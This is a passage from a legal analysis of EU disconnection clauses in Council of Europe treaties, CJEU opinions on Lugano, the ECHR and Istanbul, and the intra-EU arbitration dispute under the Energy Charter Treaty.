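The Committee of Ministers adopted the protocol on 17 November 2021, and 22 countries signed it when it opened for signature on 12 May 2022. The text is in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2022). Article 15 first applies Article 39(2) of the convention to the protocol, as the lawyers recommended. It then adds that EU members "may, in their mutual relations, apply European Union law" on the matters the protocol covers. A further paragraph keeps the protocol fully applicable between EU members and other parties.

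With "shall", as in the Warsaw conventions, the treaty itself requires EU members to apply EU rules. If a French prosecutor sent an Irish company an order under the protocol where an EU rule applied, the company could then object that the protocol gave France no such power against Ireland. With "may", the order has a valid basis in the protocol. EU law determines whether the prosecutor should have used an EU order instead, and the Commission can take France to court over it. If EU law allows either, the prosecutor can still use the protocol.

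Article 15 lets members use EU law whether it is wider or narrower than the treaty. The 2010 tax clause instead lets them use the tax treaty, but only where it is wider than EU law.

For countries outside the EU, the more important difference is that the EU paragraph has no consistency proviso, unlike the Warsaw clause and Article 39(2). These countries could argue that the proviso in Article 39(2) still applies, because the preceding paragraph of Article 15 imports it. The EU could reply that a separate paragraph on its members would be pointless if they faced the same condition as everyone else. The Council of Europe's explanatory report mentions the proviso when discussing the general clause but not the EU paragraph, which slightly favours the EU's reading. The EU accepted a weaker verb than it had asked for, and may have gained more freedom in return.

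The report also defines EU law broadly, to cover legislation, administrative provisions and court decisions. The definition extends to dealings between members and the EU's institutions and agencies. A single judgment could therefore change the rules that apply among members. Where EU law does not deal with a matter, the protocol still governs it among them.

The Commission was evidently satisfied, since it proposed in 2021 that member states ratify the protocol "in the interest of the European Union". Agence Europe's *EU Council gives green light for signature of Second Protocol* reports that the Council authorised signature on 5 April 2022, when the e-evidence legislation was still under negotiation. The EU adopted the e-evidence regulation in 2023, and it applies from 18 August 2026.

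### A French prosecutor and two providers

Suppose that the protocol has the five ratifications it needs to be in force and that France, Ireland and the United States are all parties. A prosecutor in Lyon wants to know who opened an email account with a provider in Ireland. France and Ireland are both EU members and the e-evidence regulation covers subscriber information, so the prosecutor sends the provider a European Production Order. The provider has 10 days to answer. If it refuses, the prosecutor can ask the Irish authorities to enforce the order.

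Under Article 7 of the protocol, the same request would go more slowly. The provider would have 30 days to reply, or longer if the order allowed it. Ireland could require a copy of every such order with a summary of the facts, and could instruct the provider not to answer if, for example, disclosure might harm an Irish investigation. If the provider refused or did not reply, the prosecutor could enforce the order only through the Irish authorities, under Article 8 or another form of mutual assistance. The EU rule is quicker here, unlike in the example of the imaginary 2030 convention, but a suspect might prefer the protocol because it lets the provider's home state object.

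Now suppose the account is with a small hosting company in Ohio that has no customers in Europe. The e-evidence regulation does not apply to this company because it covers only providers that offer services in the EU. The protocol applies in full between France and the United States, and the prosecutor can send the company an order under Article 7. But a party may reserve the right not to apply that article. If the United States had done so, the prosecutor would have to send the order to the American authorities under Article 8 and ask them to compel the company to produce the data.

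A large American provider with millions of European users is a harder case. The e-evidence regulation applies to it even if its headquarters and servers are in California, because it offers services in the EU. The prosecutor can therefore choose between an EU order and an order under the protocol, which does not restrict cooperation through other agreements or domestic law. The protocol has the advantage that the United States has consented to it. The United States has not consented to EU orders, and if American law forbade the disclosure, a company that received one would have to break one law or the other. In 2019, EU ministers instructed the Commission to use the protocol to reduce such conflicts. On the same day they gave it a second mandate, for an agreement on electronic evidence with the United States, as the European Commission's *Security Union* (2019) announced. France and the United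 States could use such an agreement between themselves under Article 39(2), which still applies between an EU member and a non-member.

Countries outside the EU can keep rights over evidence even after it enters the EU. Suppose one of them, which has no separate data-protection agreement with France, sends a French prosecutor evidence under the protocol, and a colleague in Germany asks for a copy. France must first get the sending country's consent, even though EU law has plenty of rules on sharing evidence between member states. The drafters discussed this example, and they considered the paragraph on full application "vital" for countries outside the EU.

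### The asset-recovery protocol

On 14 October 2026, the day it opened for signature, the EU signed a treaty that again uses "shall". The treaty is an additional protocol to the 2005 Warsaw convention on money laundering, and it helps states trace, freeze and confiscate criminal property, including crypto-assets. The Council of Europe (2026) adopted it in Chișinău on 15 May, at the same ministers' meeting where the EU ratified the AI Convention. Georgia, Greece, Hungary, Luxembourg, Monaco, Montenegro, San Marino and the United Kingdom signed it on the same day as the EU.

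Article 42(4) repeats the Warsaw clause almost word for word, including its conditions. It keeps the reference to "European Community" rules, although the Community ceased to exist in 2009.

The two protocols probably differ because their parent treaties do. The Budapest Convention has a general savings clause and nothing on the EU, so the EU had to argue for an addition. The laundering convention already had the EU clause, and Article 36 of its new protocol applies the convention's provisions to the protocol with any necessary changes. Copying the clause was the easiest course, and omitting it would have made it unclear whether it applied anyway.

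The asset-recovery protocol also has a savings clause, but its condition is stricter than the Budapest Convention's. Under Article 42(3), parties may use another agreement instead of the protocol "if it facilitates international co-operation". For example, national asset-recovery offices must answer routine requests for information within 14 days. If Norway and Iceland were parties and had a Nordic arrangement that allowed 30 days, they could not rely on it, because it would slow cooperation. But if an EU rule allowed 30 days, France and Germany would have to apply it unless it defeated the protocol's object and purpose.

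| Clause | Who may rely on it | What it provides | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 39(2) | Any parties | They may use their own arrangements | Consistent with the convention's objectives and principles |
| Cybercrime protocol, Article 15(1)(b) | EU members | They may use EU law | No proviso of its own |
| Asset-recovery protocol, Article 42(3) | Any parties | They may use their own arrangements | The arrangement facilitates cooperation |
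| Asset-recovery protocol, Article 42(4) | EU members | They must use EU rules | A rule fits the case; object and purpose |

The EU's rules currently seem to be at least as demanding as the protocol's. Suppose the Luxembourg police freeze two stolen cars, one at Greece's request and the other at Montenegro's, and nobody disputes who owns them. Under the protocol, Luxembourg must give "priority consideration" to returning the Montenegrin car. A 2018 EU regulation obliges Luxembourg to return the Greek car once certain conditions are met. The disconnection clause therefore benefits the Greek owner without depriving the Montenegrin owner of anything the protocol promises. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) describes the protocol's rules as largely inspired by EU law, which explains the overlap.

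The match may not last, because a new directive replaces the EU's current money-laundering directive on 10 July 2027 and Article 42(4) applies to whatever rules the EU has at the time. The rules also vary within the EU. Ireland and Denmark do not take part in the 2018 regulation, so EU decisions from 2003 and 2006 still govern freezing and confiscation between them and the other members. If those decisions have no rule on returning a stolen car, the protocol applies between France and Ireland but not between France and Germany.

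An outsider would need a guide to these arrangements. The explanatory report by the Council of Europe (2026) covers the "so-called 'disconnection clause'" in a sentence or two, though it compares some individual articles with EU law. The Commission's proposal to EU ministers is more useful because it names the EU act that covers each group of the protocol's articles. Attaching that list to the protocol and keeping it up to date would provide much of the transparency that the legal advisers of CAHDI asked for in 2008.

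CAHDI had also expected disconnection clauses to become less necessary where the EU joined a treaty alongside its members. The Commission proposed that the EU and its members both join this protocol, because the members keep some of the powers involved, but the protocol still contains a clause. To ratify the protocol, the EU must also ratify the laundering convention, either beforehand or at the same time. It signed the convention in April 2009 but has not yet ratified it. The convention's rules of procedure provide for new monitoring rules once the "European Community" has ratified, so nobody yet knows how the other parties will check the EU's compliance.

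## Three EU Court opinions: Lugano, the European Convention on Human Rights and Istanbul

Under Article 218(11) TFEU, the European Parliament, the Council, the Commission or any member state may ask the Court of Justice whether a planned treaty is compatible with the EU treaties. They can ask before the text is final, or after the EU has signed the treaty but not yet ratified it. If the Court finds the treaty incompatible, the EU cannot join unless the negotiators change the text or the member states amend the EU treaties. The check comes before ratification because a ratified treaty binds the EU towards the other parties even if the Court later finds that it conflicts with EU law. The Court can also decide whether the EU's competence is exclusive or shared with the member states. Only EU institutions and member states submit arguments, so non-EU countries have no part in the proceedings.

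### Lugano: a clause as a sign of conflict

When a Spanish company and a Norwegian one have a contract dispute, the two countries need rules on which country's courts hear the case and whether the other must enforce the judgment. The members of the European Community agreed on such rules among themselves in the Brussels Convention of 1968. In 1988 they extended nearly the same rules to a group of neighbouring countries through the Lugano Convention. The Community later replaced the Brussels Convention with a regulation, which took effect in March 2002 for every member except Denmark. By 2006, Iceland, Norway and Switzerland were the only non-EU countries using the Lugano Convention.

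The Lugano Convention needed updating to match. In October 2002 ministers authorised the Commission to negotiate a new version, but they disagreed about whether the Community should join alone or with its members, and in March 2003 they asked the Court of Justice for an opinion. *Opinion 1/03* (2006) sets out the arguments on each side.

Many of them concerned Article 54B of the old convention, which the new one was to follow. It was a disconnection clause with exceptions. The convention still governed if the defendant lived in an outside country, if that country's courts had exclusive jurisdiction, if the same dispute was before the courts of a member state and an outside country, or if a judgment from one had to be recognised or enforced in the other.

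Several governments wanted to remain parties in their own right, and they relied on the disconnection clause to argue that the convention would not affect common rules. The United Kingdom argued that, because of the clause, the regulation and the convention governed different matters and could not affect each other. Germany added that the drafters could have achieved the same result with narrower rules on recognising judgments. France and Italy, however, thought the Community's competence was exclusive.

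The Commission, which has asked for disconnection clauses in many other negotiations, called this one a "misguided attempt" to prejudge the question of exclusive competence. It argued that exclusive competence had to rest on objective criteria that the Court could check, because otherwise governments could keep their seats at any negotiation by adding such a clause.

Member states do not always welcome disconnection clauses. Láncos describes how they blocked one in the talks that created the World Trade Organization because they suspected the Commission of using it to undermine their full membership. But they defended the Lugano clause, which seemed to protect their participation in the treaty.

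The Court sided with the Commission. It had held in 2002 that Denmark broke Community law by making an aviation agreement with the United States, even though the agreement required compliance with the Community's regulation on air fares, because Denmark had no power to act alone. By the same logic, a disconnection clause prevents conflicts when a treaty is applied, but competence must be settled before the treaty is concluded. The clause therefore did not guarantee that Community rules would be unaffected, and the Court said it "may provide an indication that those rules are affected". The reasoning seems to be that such a clause is needed only where the two sets of rules overlap.

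The Court then found that the convention affected the regulation even where the two had identical articles. For example, a woman might claim that she owns the Swiss chalet of her brother, who lives in France. The regulation reserves disputes about land to the courts of the member state where the land lies. Switzerland is not a member state, so the ordinary rule applies and she sues in France, where her brother lives. The convention has the same rule about land but also covers land in Switzerland, so a Swiss court hears the case instead of the French one.

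The exceptions to the clause had a similar effect. For disputes about a branch's business, the regulation treats an outside insurer as if it were based in the member state where the branch is. If a Norwegian insurer has a branch in Hamburg, the convention could govern such a dispute instead, because the insurer is based in Norway. The convention would also oblige members to recognise judgments from the three outside countries without any special procedure, although recognition under the regulation depends on trust between members' courts. The Court concluded that the Community's competence was exclusive.

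In a 2006 case note, summarised on the website Conflict of Laws, Schroeter argued that the Court had not shown that the convention would affect the regulation, and that it had misunderstood the legal relevance of disconnection clauses. The second criticism has some force. A careful drafter might add the same clause to a treaty that barely touched EU law, and by the Court's reasoning that precaution would count as evidence of a problem. But the Court treated the clause only as a possible indication. Its conclusion rests on the convention's main provisions, and its chalet example would hold without the clause.

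The opinion also explains when a treaty on the same subject leaves EU rules unaffected. If the treaty and the EU rules both set only minimum standards, a state can satisfy both by meeting the higher one, and the EU's competence need not be exclusive. The Court had reached that result in 1993 for parts of a labour convention on chemicals. Where EU rules cover an area "to a large extent", the Court looks at their nature, their content and how they are likely to develop. The Council used much the same phrase in 2026 to claim exclusive EU competence over the AI Convention.

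In the Lugano case, the Community was protecting a single system for deciding which court hears a dispute. Any gap in that system could leave two courts competent or none. The Community signed the new convention in 2007 in place of its members, with Denmark as a separate party, so the Community and Denmark were the only pair of parties a disconnection clause could cover. Article 64 still preserves the Community's regulation among the members. This matters because the convention allocates cases to courts, and a judge in Lyon has to know which of two almost identical texts to apply.

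Iceland, Norway and Switzerland lost no rights, though they had limited influence over the convention's content. The Commission had instructions to align the convention with the regulation as far as possible. Under a protocol to the 1988 convention, the parties had to consider promptly whether to amend it if a state thought a Community act was incompatible with it. The Community's member states gave up more, because exclusive competence restricts their freedom to negotiate with particular neighbours. Spain had argued at the hearing that geography or history might give a country good reason to do so.

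### Human rights: disputes and mutual trust

The European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 is the Council of Europe's central treaty. All 46 member states are parties, and anyone who thinks one of them has violated their rights can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg after trying the national courts. The EU is not a party, so nobody can bring such a complaint against it directly, although the EU treaties have required it to join since 2009.

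Negotiators agreed a draft in April 2013 for the EU to join the European Convention on Human Rights, and the Commission asked the Court of Justice about it that July. In *Opinion 2/13* (2014), the Court held that the draft was incompatible with the EU treaties. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency counts 11 issues that the negotiators had to fix. Johansen wrote in *The Reinterpretation of TFEU Article 344 in Opinion 2/13* that nobody seemed to have expected such an uncompromising opinion. Two of the Court's objections concerned relations among EU member states.

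One of the EU Court's objections to joining the European Convention on Human Rights concerned disputes between member states. Article 33 of the convention lets any party bring a case against any other, while Article 344 TFEU forbids member states to take disputes about EU law outside the EU system. The two articles could coexist while the convention was not part of EU law, but accession would make it part of EU law. If Austria then took Hungary to the European Court of Human Rights over the treatment of asylum seekers, it might breach Article 344.

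The Commission saw no need for a rule making such cases inadmissible. According to FRA's *CJEU Case Opinion 2/13*, it argued that bringing one would already breach Article 344, and that it could pursue the offending state through the EU's own courts. Precedent supported this argument, since the Court had ruled against Ireland in 2006 for taking the United Kingdom to an outside tribunal over the MOX nuclear plant. But the judges wanted the draft itself to exclude such cases from Strasbourg's jurisdiction. The Court also relied on Article 344 in its later energy rulings.

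The other objection was about mutual trust. Under a European arrest warrant, a French judge surrenders a suspect to Romania on the assumption that Romania respects fundamental rights, and may question this only in exceptional circumstances. According to the Court of Justice's summary, the European Convention on Human Rights would make EU members parties in their relations with each other as well as with outsiders. Each would have to check whether the others had observed fundamental rights, which could upset the EU's balance, and the draft accession agreement had "no provision to prevent such a development".

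With that complaint, the Court was in effect asking for a form of disconnection. It accepted that the convention would apply in full between an EU member and an outsider, but objected to its effects between two members. The first objection to the human rights draft was unusual in form, because the Court wanted to close a forum to the members while leaving the rights themselves untouched. The second was closer to the television clause of 1989, because the convention could require a check that EU law normally forbids.

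It is harder to see why accession would create this problem, since all the members were already parties to the convention and owed its duties to one another. In 2016 the Strasbourg court ruled in a Latvian case about enforcing a foreign judgment that states must not apply mutual trust mechanically at the expense of human rights. In 2021 it applied the same principle to French arrest-warrant cases. The EU's staying out of the convention has therefore not protected mutual trust from review.

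### The draft of 2023

Negotiations among the 46 states and the EU resumed in 2020. In March 2023 the parties unanimously and provisionally agreed on everything except foreign policy. PACE, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, praised their sense of compromise. The Council of Europe's *Report to the CDDH* (2023), addressed to its human rights steering committee, contains the text.

Article 4 meets the objection about disputes. The EU and its members may not use Article 33 against each other at all, and two members may not use it against each other where their dispute concerns EU law. If only part of a case concerns EU law and the rest can stand alone, the rest goes ahead. With the EU as the 47th party, there would be 1,081 pairs:

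| Pair | Number | Cases between the two parties in Strasbourg |
|---|---|---|
| The EU and one of its members | 27 | None |
| Two EU members | 351 | Only on matters outside EU law |
| An outsider and either the EU or a member | 532 | As for any other party |
| Two outsiders | 171 | As for any other party |

The explanatory report confirms that the restriction does not apply to cases between non-EU parties and the EU or its members. The restriction therefore has the basic structure of a disconnection clause, although it covers only one procedure and does not replace any rules.

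If Austria sued Hungary anyway, the Strasbourg court would have to give the EU, on request, time to assess whether the case concerned EU law. According to *EU Accession to the ECHR* (2026), an article in the journal *European Papers*, the Commission would probably start infringement proceedings and send the result to the court, which would then not rule on the EU part of the case. The Warsaw clause, by contrast, does not specify who decides whether an EU rule governs a subject.

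The EU's view carries even more weight in a second procedure, which applies when someone complains about a member state that was carrying out EU law. The EU can join the case as a co-respondent, and if the complaint succeeds, the two are jointly responsible. The Strasbourg court must treat the EU's assessment of whether the conditions for joining are met as "determinative and authoritative". *EU Accession to the ECHR* describes such provisions as self-judging and reports that the EU institutions are struggling to agree on the internal rules for making these assessments. CAHDI worried in 2008 about outsiders consenting to EU rules they did not know, and many of the rules for this procedure do not exist yet.

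Article 5 stops national courts in the EU from asking the European Court of Human Rights for an advisory opinion on a question within the field of EU law. When EU law requires a reference, they must put the question to the Court of Justice. The person affected can still complain to the Strasbourg court afterwards.

Article 6 provides that accession "shall not affect" the principle of mutual trust within the EU, and that the protection of the rights in the convention "shall be ensured". The second requirement works like a consistency proviso, but is stronger than those in the Warsaw conventions because it protects the rights themselves and not just the treaty's object and purpose. The article does not explain what the French judge should do if the two requirements conflict. The explanatory report refers to the existing Strasbourg judgments, so little will probably change.

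The Committee of Ministers supervises how states carry out Strasbourg judgments, and the EU and its members would hold 28 of its 47 votes. The draft also includes a special rule that would prevent them from deciding matters alone or with only a few allies. The negotiators specified that the rule sets no precedent for other conventions, so non-EU states have little basis for citing it when the EU asks for 27 votes under the AI Convention.

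On paper, Norway or Switzerland would lose nothing and would gain the right to bring a case against the EU, while EU members would lose a remedy against one another. People whom one member surrenders to another have more at stake, because their protection depends on how judges balance the two sentences of Article 6.

EU accession to the European Convention on Human Rights remains uncertain. Most EU foreign policy decisions lie outside the jurisdiction of the Court of Justice, which refused in 2014 to let the European Court of Human Rights review acts that the Court of Justice could not review itself. The negotiators therefore left the foreign policy issue for the EU to resolve. In November 2025 the Commission asked the Court of Justice for a new opinion (Opinion 1/25), and the Court scheduled a hearing for 7–8 December 2026. *Why the Court of Justice Should Say No Again to EU Accession* (Butler,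 2026) argues that the refusal should stand because the EU treaties' design for foreign policy has not changed. *Between lights and shadows*, in the journal *Eurojus*, questions whether the request is admissible.

After a favourable opinion, the EU would still need a unanimous vote in the Council, the European Parliament's consent and approval by every member state under its own constitution (Council of the EU, 2025). The non-EU parties must also ratify the agreement, and they have reserved their final consent until they see how the EU has dealt with foreign policy.

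### Istanbul: joining without a disconnection clause

The Council of Europe's 2011 convention on violence against women and domestic violence (the Istanbul Convention) expressly allows the EU to join but has no disconnection clause. Article 71, a savings clause for all parties, provides that the convention does not affect their obligations under other international instruments on the same matters. Under Article 73, any law giving victims more favourable rights also continues to apply.

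A savings clause is enough for the Istanbul Convention because most of its duties are minimum standards, like those in the chemicals convention. For example, it requires a free, round-the-clock telephone helpline. If an EU directive required one for only 12 hours a day, Germany could comply with both by running the line around the clock. The two texts would conflict only if EU law forbade the higher standard, and EU legislation on victims mostly sets minimum rules. A disconnection clause without a proviso would have been worse for victims, because EU members could have applied the 12-hour rule among themselves.

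The EU signed the Istanbul Convention in 2017, but some member states opposed it, and the Council delayed ratification while it waited for the members to reach a "common accord". The European Parliament asked the Court whether that was lawful. In Opinion 1/19, of October 2021, the Court held that the Council could choose to wait for wider agreement but could not make it a condition, because the EU treaties set the voting rules. It also accepted that the EU could join through two separate decisions if the special positions of Ireland and Denmark required this.

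The EU joined the Istanbul Convention in June 2023, when six of its members had still not ratified it. It joined only the parts covering its own institutions and staff, judicial cooperation in criminal matters, and asylum. Those parts bind all the members as a matter of EU law, including those that never ratified the convention, so the EU extended the convention's reach while protecting its own power to act where its rules were at stake.

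A Bulgarian case shows the difference the missing disconnection clause can make. Treaties the EU has joined rank above its directives, and Láncos reports Maja Smrkolj's point that a disconnection clause overrides this ranking. In January 2024 the Court of Justice ruled on the asylum claim of a Kurdish woman from Türkiye who feared that her family would kill her. It interpreted the EU's asylum directive in line with the Istanbul Convention, although Bulgaria had not ratified the convention. If the convention had a clause putting EU rules first among EU members, Bulgaria could have argued for reading the directive on its own.

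Outside parties lost nothing and gained a new party that is responsible for its own conduct. They have difficulty knowing how much of the treaty the EU has taken on, because that depends on how powers are divided between the EU and its member states. Odermatt notes that, in other treaties, outside states have asked for declarations of competence to find this out.

GREVIO, the group of independent experts that monitors the convention, faces the same difficulty. The convention has no separate monitoring procedure for the EU, so the EU must report on its measures like any other party, while the members that have ratified report on theirs. To avoid duplication, the EU adopted a code of conduct in 2023. According to *EU Accession to the ECHR*, the code determines who reports on matters where the EU and its members share powers, and requires them to coordinate their positions in GREVIO's work.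 This could leave gaps if each side assumes the other has covered a subject. But the code is internal to the EU, so GREVIO can still put the same question to the EU and to Germany.

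## The Energy Charter Treaty: a dispute over a clause that was never written

The Istanbul Convention works without a disconnection clause because most of its duties are minimum standards. The Energy Charter Treaty (ECT) has no express disconnection clause either, and investors, governments and courts have argued for more than a decade over whether it contains one by implication.

European governments began negotiating the treaty soon after communist rule collapsed in Eastern Europe. Ankersmit (2023) explains in *Withdrawal from mixed agreements under EU law* that its main purpose was to encourage and protect foreign investment in the region's energy industries. The European Communities and their member states signed it in Lisbon on 17 December 1994, and it entered into force in April 1998. The European Commission has counted 53 parties, including the EU, 26 of its members and Euratom, a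 separate organisation for nuclear energy to which all EU states belong.

Article 26 lets an investor from one party take another party's government to international arbitration. Suppose a Danish fund builds a solar park in Spain, and Spain then cuts the subsidies the fund relied on. If the two sides do not settle within three months, the fund can go to the Spanish courts or to a panel of arbitrators. Spain cannot refuse arbitration, because each party gives its "unconditional consent" in the treaty, with a few listed exceptions. Many of these panels work under the rules of ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes. ICSID's member states must enforce its awards of money as if they were final judgments of their own courts.

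Denmark and Spain both joined the treaty and are EU members. In 2018, EU investors had more than 50 cases pending against EU governments under the ECT, most of them against Spain, Italy and the Czech Republic over cuts to solar subsidies.

### The clause that the negotiators dropped

In its *Decision on the Achmea Issue* (2018), an ICSID tribunal found that the EU had proposed a disconnection clause and that the negotiators had then dropped it. The decision came in a case in which the Swedish energy company Vattenfall claimed €4.7 billion from Germany for phasing out nuclear power. The tribunal relied on an August 1992 draft of the treaty and a March 1994 draft ministerial declaration, both of which Vattenfall had submitted. The sequence suggests that the EU first sought an article in the treaty, then a ministerial declaration, and got neither.

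The tribunal did not explain why the clause disappeared. It inferred that the negotiators had left it out on purpose and therefore meant the treaty to bind EU members towards one another. The Community already had a disconnection clause in the 1988 tax convention, so it knew how to write one. The ECT negotiators also agreed on a narrow exception, under which a 1920 treaty on the Norwegian archipelago of Svalbard would prevail over the ECT in any conflict. But a government may also drop a proposal because it no longer thinks it necessary, and Spain has argued that no clause was needed.

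The EU's later actions make that explanation less convincing. In 1997 it had to give the treaty's secretariat a written statement of its policy on arbitration. It wrote that the Communities and their members would decide among themselves who should answer a claim by an investor from "another Contracting Party". It did not mention claims by one member's investors against another member. Later, in talks on an energy transit protocol, the EU asked for an express clause excluding energy flows within the EU. This was one of three issues still open when negotiators tried to restart the talks in 2009, according to the Energy Charter Secretariat's *Transit Protocol*. The request shows that the EU did not want to depend on an implied clause, though a cautious lawyer might ask for an express clause even when one is already implied.

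### Spain's case for an implied clause

Spain argued for an implied disconnection clause against RREEF, an infrastructure investor that sued through one company in Luxembourg and another in Jersey, a British island outside the EU. ICSID's *Decision on Jurisdiction* (2016) records Spain's arguments. Spain maintained that because the EU is a party to the ECT, an investor from Luxembourg is not from "another" party when it invests in Spain. It also argued that the EU has its own system for protecting investors, and that Article 344 TFEU reserves disputes about EU law to the EU's courts. In Spain's view, a written clause was unnecessary because member states could not have joined a treaty incompatible with EU law. Spain added that the Court of Justice had found disconnection clauses useless in fields that EU law fully harmonises, which seems to be a reading of the Lugano opinion.

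The tribunal rejected all of these arguments. It said the Court's rulings on disconnection clauses concerned the division of powers between the EU and its members, which was not at issue. It reasoned that a treaty without such a clause applies in full to every party. Because the ECT forbids reservations, relations among EU members could be excluded only in the treaty's text. Article 26 already contains express exceptions to the parties' consent, which makes it hard to add an unwritten one. And if tribunals could imply disconnection clauses, the explicit ones in other treaties would have no clear function.

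The tribunal also thought that EU law did not forbid this kind of arbitration, so the negotiators had nothing to disconnect. This was the weakest part of its reasoning, because the Court of Justice found a conflict two years later. As a fallback, the RREEF tribunal had added that it would have to apply the ECT in a real conflict. In 2012 the tribunal in Electrabel, a Belgian company's case against Hungary, had also accepted that it could hear the claim, but it thought that EU law would prevail over the treaty's protections if the two proved incompatible.

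The Vattenfall tribunal had a better argument in Article 16 of the ECT, a savings clause for overlapping treaties. When two parties share another agreement on investment protection or disputes, neither treaty may reduce rights under the other that are more favourable to the investor. If EU law closes off arbitration and the ECT allows it, the ECT therefore governs, and the usual rule that the later treaty prevails does not apply. The tribunal doubted that the EU treaties were the later ones anyway, since Articles 267 and 344 TFEU go back to 1957 and governments had only renumbered them. Although the ECT had no special rule for the EU, its general rule on conflicts worked against the EU.

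The tribunal also rejected Germany's other arguments. It wrote that if EU governments saw an incompatibility, it was up to them to remedy it: "It is not for this Tribunal to redraft the treaty". The case ended before the tribunal ruled on liability, and UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, lists it as settled or discontinued, with a figure of €1.425 billion.

### What the Court of Justice decided

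The Court of Justice had reached the opposite conclusion about a different treaty in March 2018, five months before the Vattenfall decision. A Dutch insurer, Achmea, had won an arbitration against Slovakia under a 1992 investment treaty between the Netherlands and Czechoslovakia. Germany's Federal Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law allowed the treaty's arbitration clause.

The Court reasoned from Article 267 TFEU, which allows national courts, and requires the highest ones, to refer questions of EU law to the Court. Arbitrators may have to interpret EU law to decide an investor's claim, but they are not a court of any member state and so cannot refer a question. National courts can review their awards only on limited grounds. By agreeing to arbitration, the two states had therefore removed disputes that might involve EU law from the system that keeps its interpretation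 uniform. The Court held that Articles 267 and 344 preclude such an arbitration clause in a treaty between member states.

Achmea concerned two countries that had both ended up in the EU, and tribunals easily distinguished it from cases under the ECT, which the EU itself had joined along with countries outside the bloc. On 2 September 2021, in Komstroy, the Court ruled that Article 26 of the ECT does not apply when an investor from one member state sues another member state. The dispute itself was between a Ukrainian company's successor and Moldova, and neither country belonged to the EU, but the arbitration had taken place in Paris, so French courts had to decide whether the award was valid. Latham & Watkins' *Green Power and the Protections of Intra-EU Energy Investment* (2022) notes that the Court also extended Achmea in 2021 to one-off arbitration agreements between an investor and a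 member state.

In Komstroy, the Court treated arbitration as a duty owed between pairs of parties, like the accident records in the imaginary 2030 convention. It reasoned that although the ECT has many parties, Article 26 governs relations between two of them at a time, so removing it between EU members does not affect outsiders. This describes the duty fairly but does not answer the tribunals' objection that the parties never agreed to remove it. In Opinion 2/13, on the European Convention on Human Rights, the Court had itself refused to rely on an unwritten exclusion and insisted that the text bar cases between members. Seven years later, in Komstroy, it accepted an unwritten exclusion from the ECT.

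The judgment came 23 years after the treaty entered into force. In the EU's view, the judgment applies from the day the Communities approved the treaty, so investors from one member state could never have relied on Article 26 against another. A Danish fund that read the text in 2008 had no way of knowing this.

### The tribunals that changed course

A tribunal first accepted Spain's intra-EU objection to jurisdiction under the ECT in June 2022, in a claim by two Danish solar investors. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a Canadian research organisation, describes the award, known as Green Power, in *ECT tribunal upholds intra-EU treaty jurisdictional objection for the first time*. Spain had raised the objection in dozens of similar cases and lost each time. This arbitration, however, had its legal seat in Sweden, where EU law is part of national law, so the tribunal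 considered whether Spain's offer to arbitrate was valid under EU law. It decided that the offer was not valid.

ICSID arbitrations have no national seat, so the reasoning did not easily apply to them. One ICSID tribunal accepted a claim against Spain in August 2020. Spain asked it to reconsider, first because of Komstroy and then because of Green Power, but the tribunal kept to its decision, according to IISD's *ICSID Tribunal upholds jurisdiction over an intra-EU Dispute*.

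On 11 October 2024, two ICSID tribunals ruled that they could not hear claims against Spain by European Solar Farms, a Danish company, and Sapec, a Belgian one. Law360's *Two ICSID tribunals decline jurisdiction over intra‑EU ECT claims against Spain* (2024) puts the total at US$78.5 million. The case note *Reading an Intra-EU Disconnection Clause into the ECT to Deny Jurisdiction* explains that the majorities found the disconnection in the treaty's own definitions, so they did not need EU law to override the treaty. Article 1(3) defines a regional economic integration organisation as one to which states have transferred competence over matters in the treaty, "including the authority to take decisions binding on them". The EU's members had transferred competence over energy, the internal market and state aid. The majorities concluded that disputes between EU members on those matters fell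 outside Article 26.

This is the best argument yet for an implied clause, since it starts from words that every party accepted. The Vattenfall tribunal had considered the same definition and held that a transfer of powers does not by itself stop the treaty applying among the members. That still seems right, because similar definitions appear in many treaties that admit blocs, including some with no disconnection clause. If the definition were enough, all of those treaties would lose their effect among members wherever the EU had competence, and the EU would not have needed to ask for a clause in the transit talks.

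It is too early to say whether other tribunals will follow. Both majorities had the same chair, who had not previously sat in an ECT case between EU parties, and in each case the investor's appointee disagreed on major points.

### One award, different courts

An investor that wins an award still has to collect the money, and its chances depend on where it tries. EU law treats awards between EU parties as having no legal effect, and courts in the member states have to follow the Court of Justice, though courts elsewhere do not. Spain can therefore break EU law by paying an award and break the ICSID Convention by not paying it.

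Switzerland's Supreme Court rejected Komstroy when Spain challenged an award to the French company EDF. According to Mondaq's *Swiss Supreme Court Upholds Intra-EU ECT Arbitration Award*, the court counted the EU's failed attempt to get a disconnection clause as a further reason to uphold the award. The request therefore hurt the EU's position.

In June 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Spain's appeal against enforcement (Economía Digital, *El Supremo de EEUU da un revés a España*, 2026). By 7 October, American courts had issued 13 judgments against Spain, the last four totalling more than €98 million (El Español, *La Justicia de Estados Unidos suma cuatro nuevas condenas contra España*, 2026). Two weeks later a Singapore court rejected Spain's appeal over an award of €291 million. But the same week a court in Belgium, an EU member, ruled for Spain against Blasket, a fund that pursues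 such awards, and Spain recovered €75.7 million (Economía Digital, *España logra una victoria judicial en Bélgica por los laudos renovables*, 2026).

El Español's *Singapur rechaza recurso de España y confirma indemnización de 291 millones* (2026) counts 27 unpaid awards worth €1.75 billion. Earlier that month, the newspaper put Spain's renewables debt at €2.3 billion. Neither total separates EU investors from others, so neither measures the cost of the missing disconnection clause.

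### Three attempts at repair

After Achmea, 23 member states agreed in 2020 to end their investment treaties with one another. They could not end the ECT this way because it has parties outside the EU. The obvious remedy was to add the missing clause, and the EU nearly did. Steptoe's *We'll Always Have Paris* reports 15 rounds of talks on modernising the treaty between July 2019 and June 2022. The resulting draft contained an express clause excluding investor arbitration in relations between members of the same bloc. The countries outside the EU accepted the clause, and Neframi (2024) found that the draft as a whole largely reflected the EU's proposal.

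The draft failed inside the EU for other reasons. It would have kept protecting investments in fossil fuels for years, and the Commission could not win the necessary majority of governments. Ankersmit lists seven members that announced they would leave the treaty, including Germany, France and Spain, and Italy had already left. The EU then decided to leave too, and its withdrawal took effect in June 2025, six months after the remaining parties adopted the modernised text.

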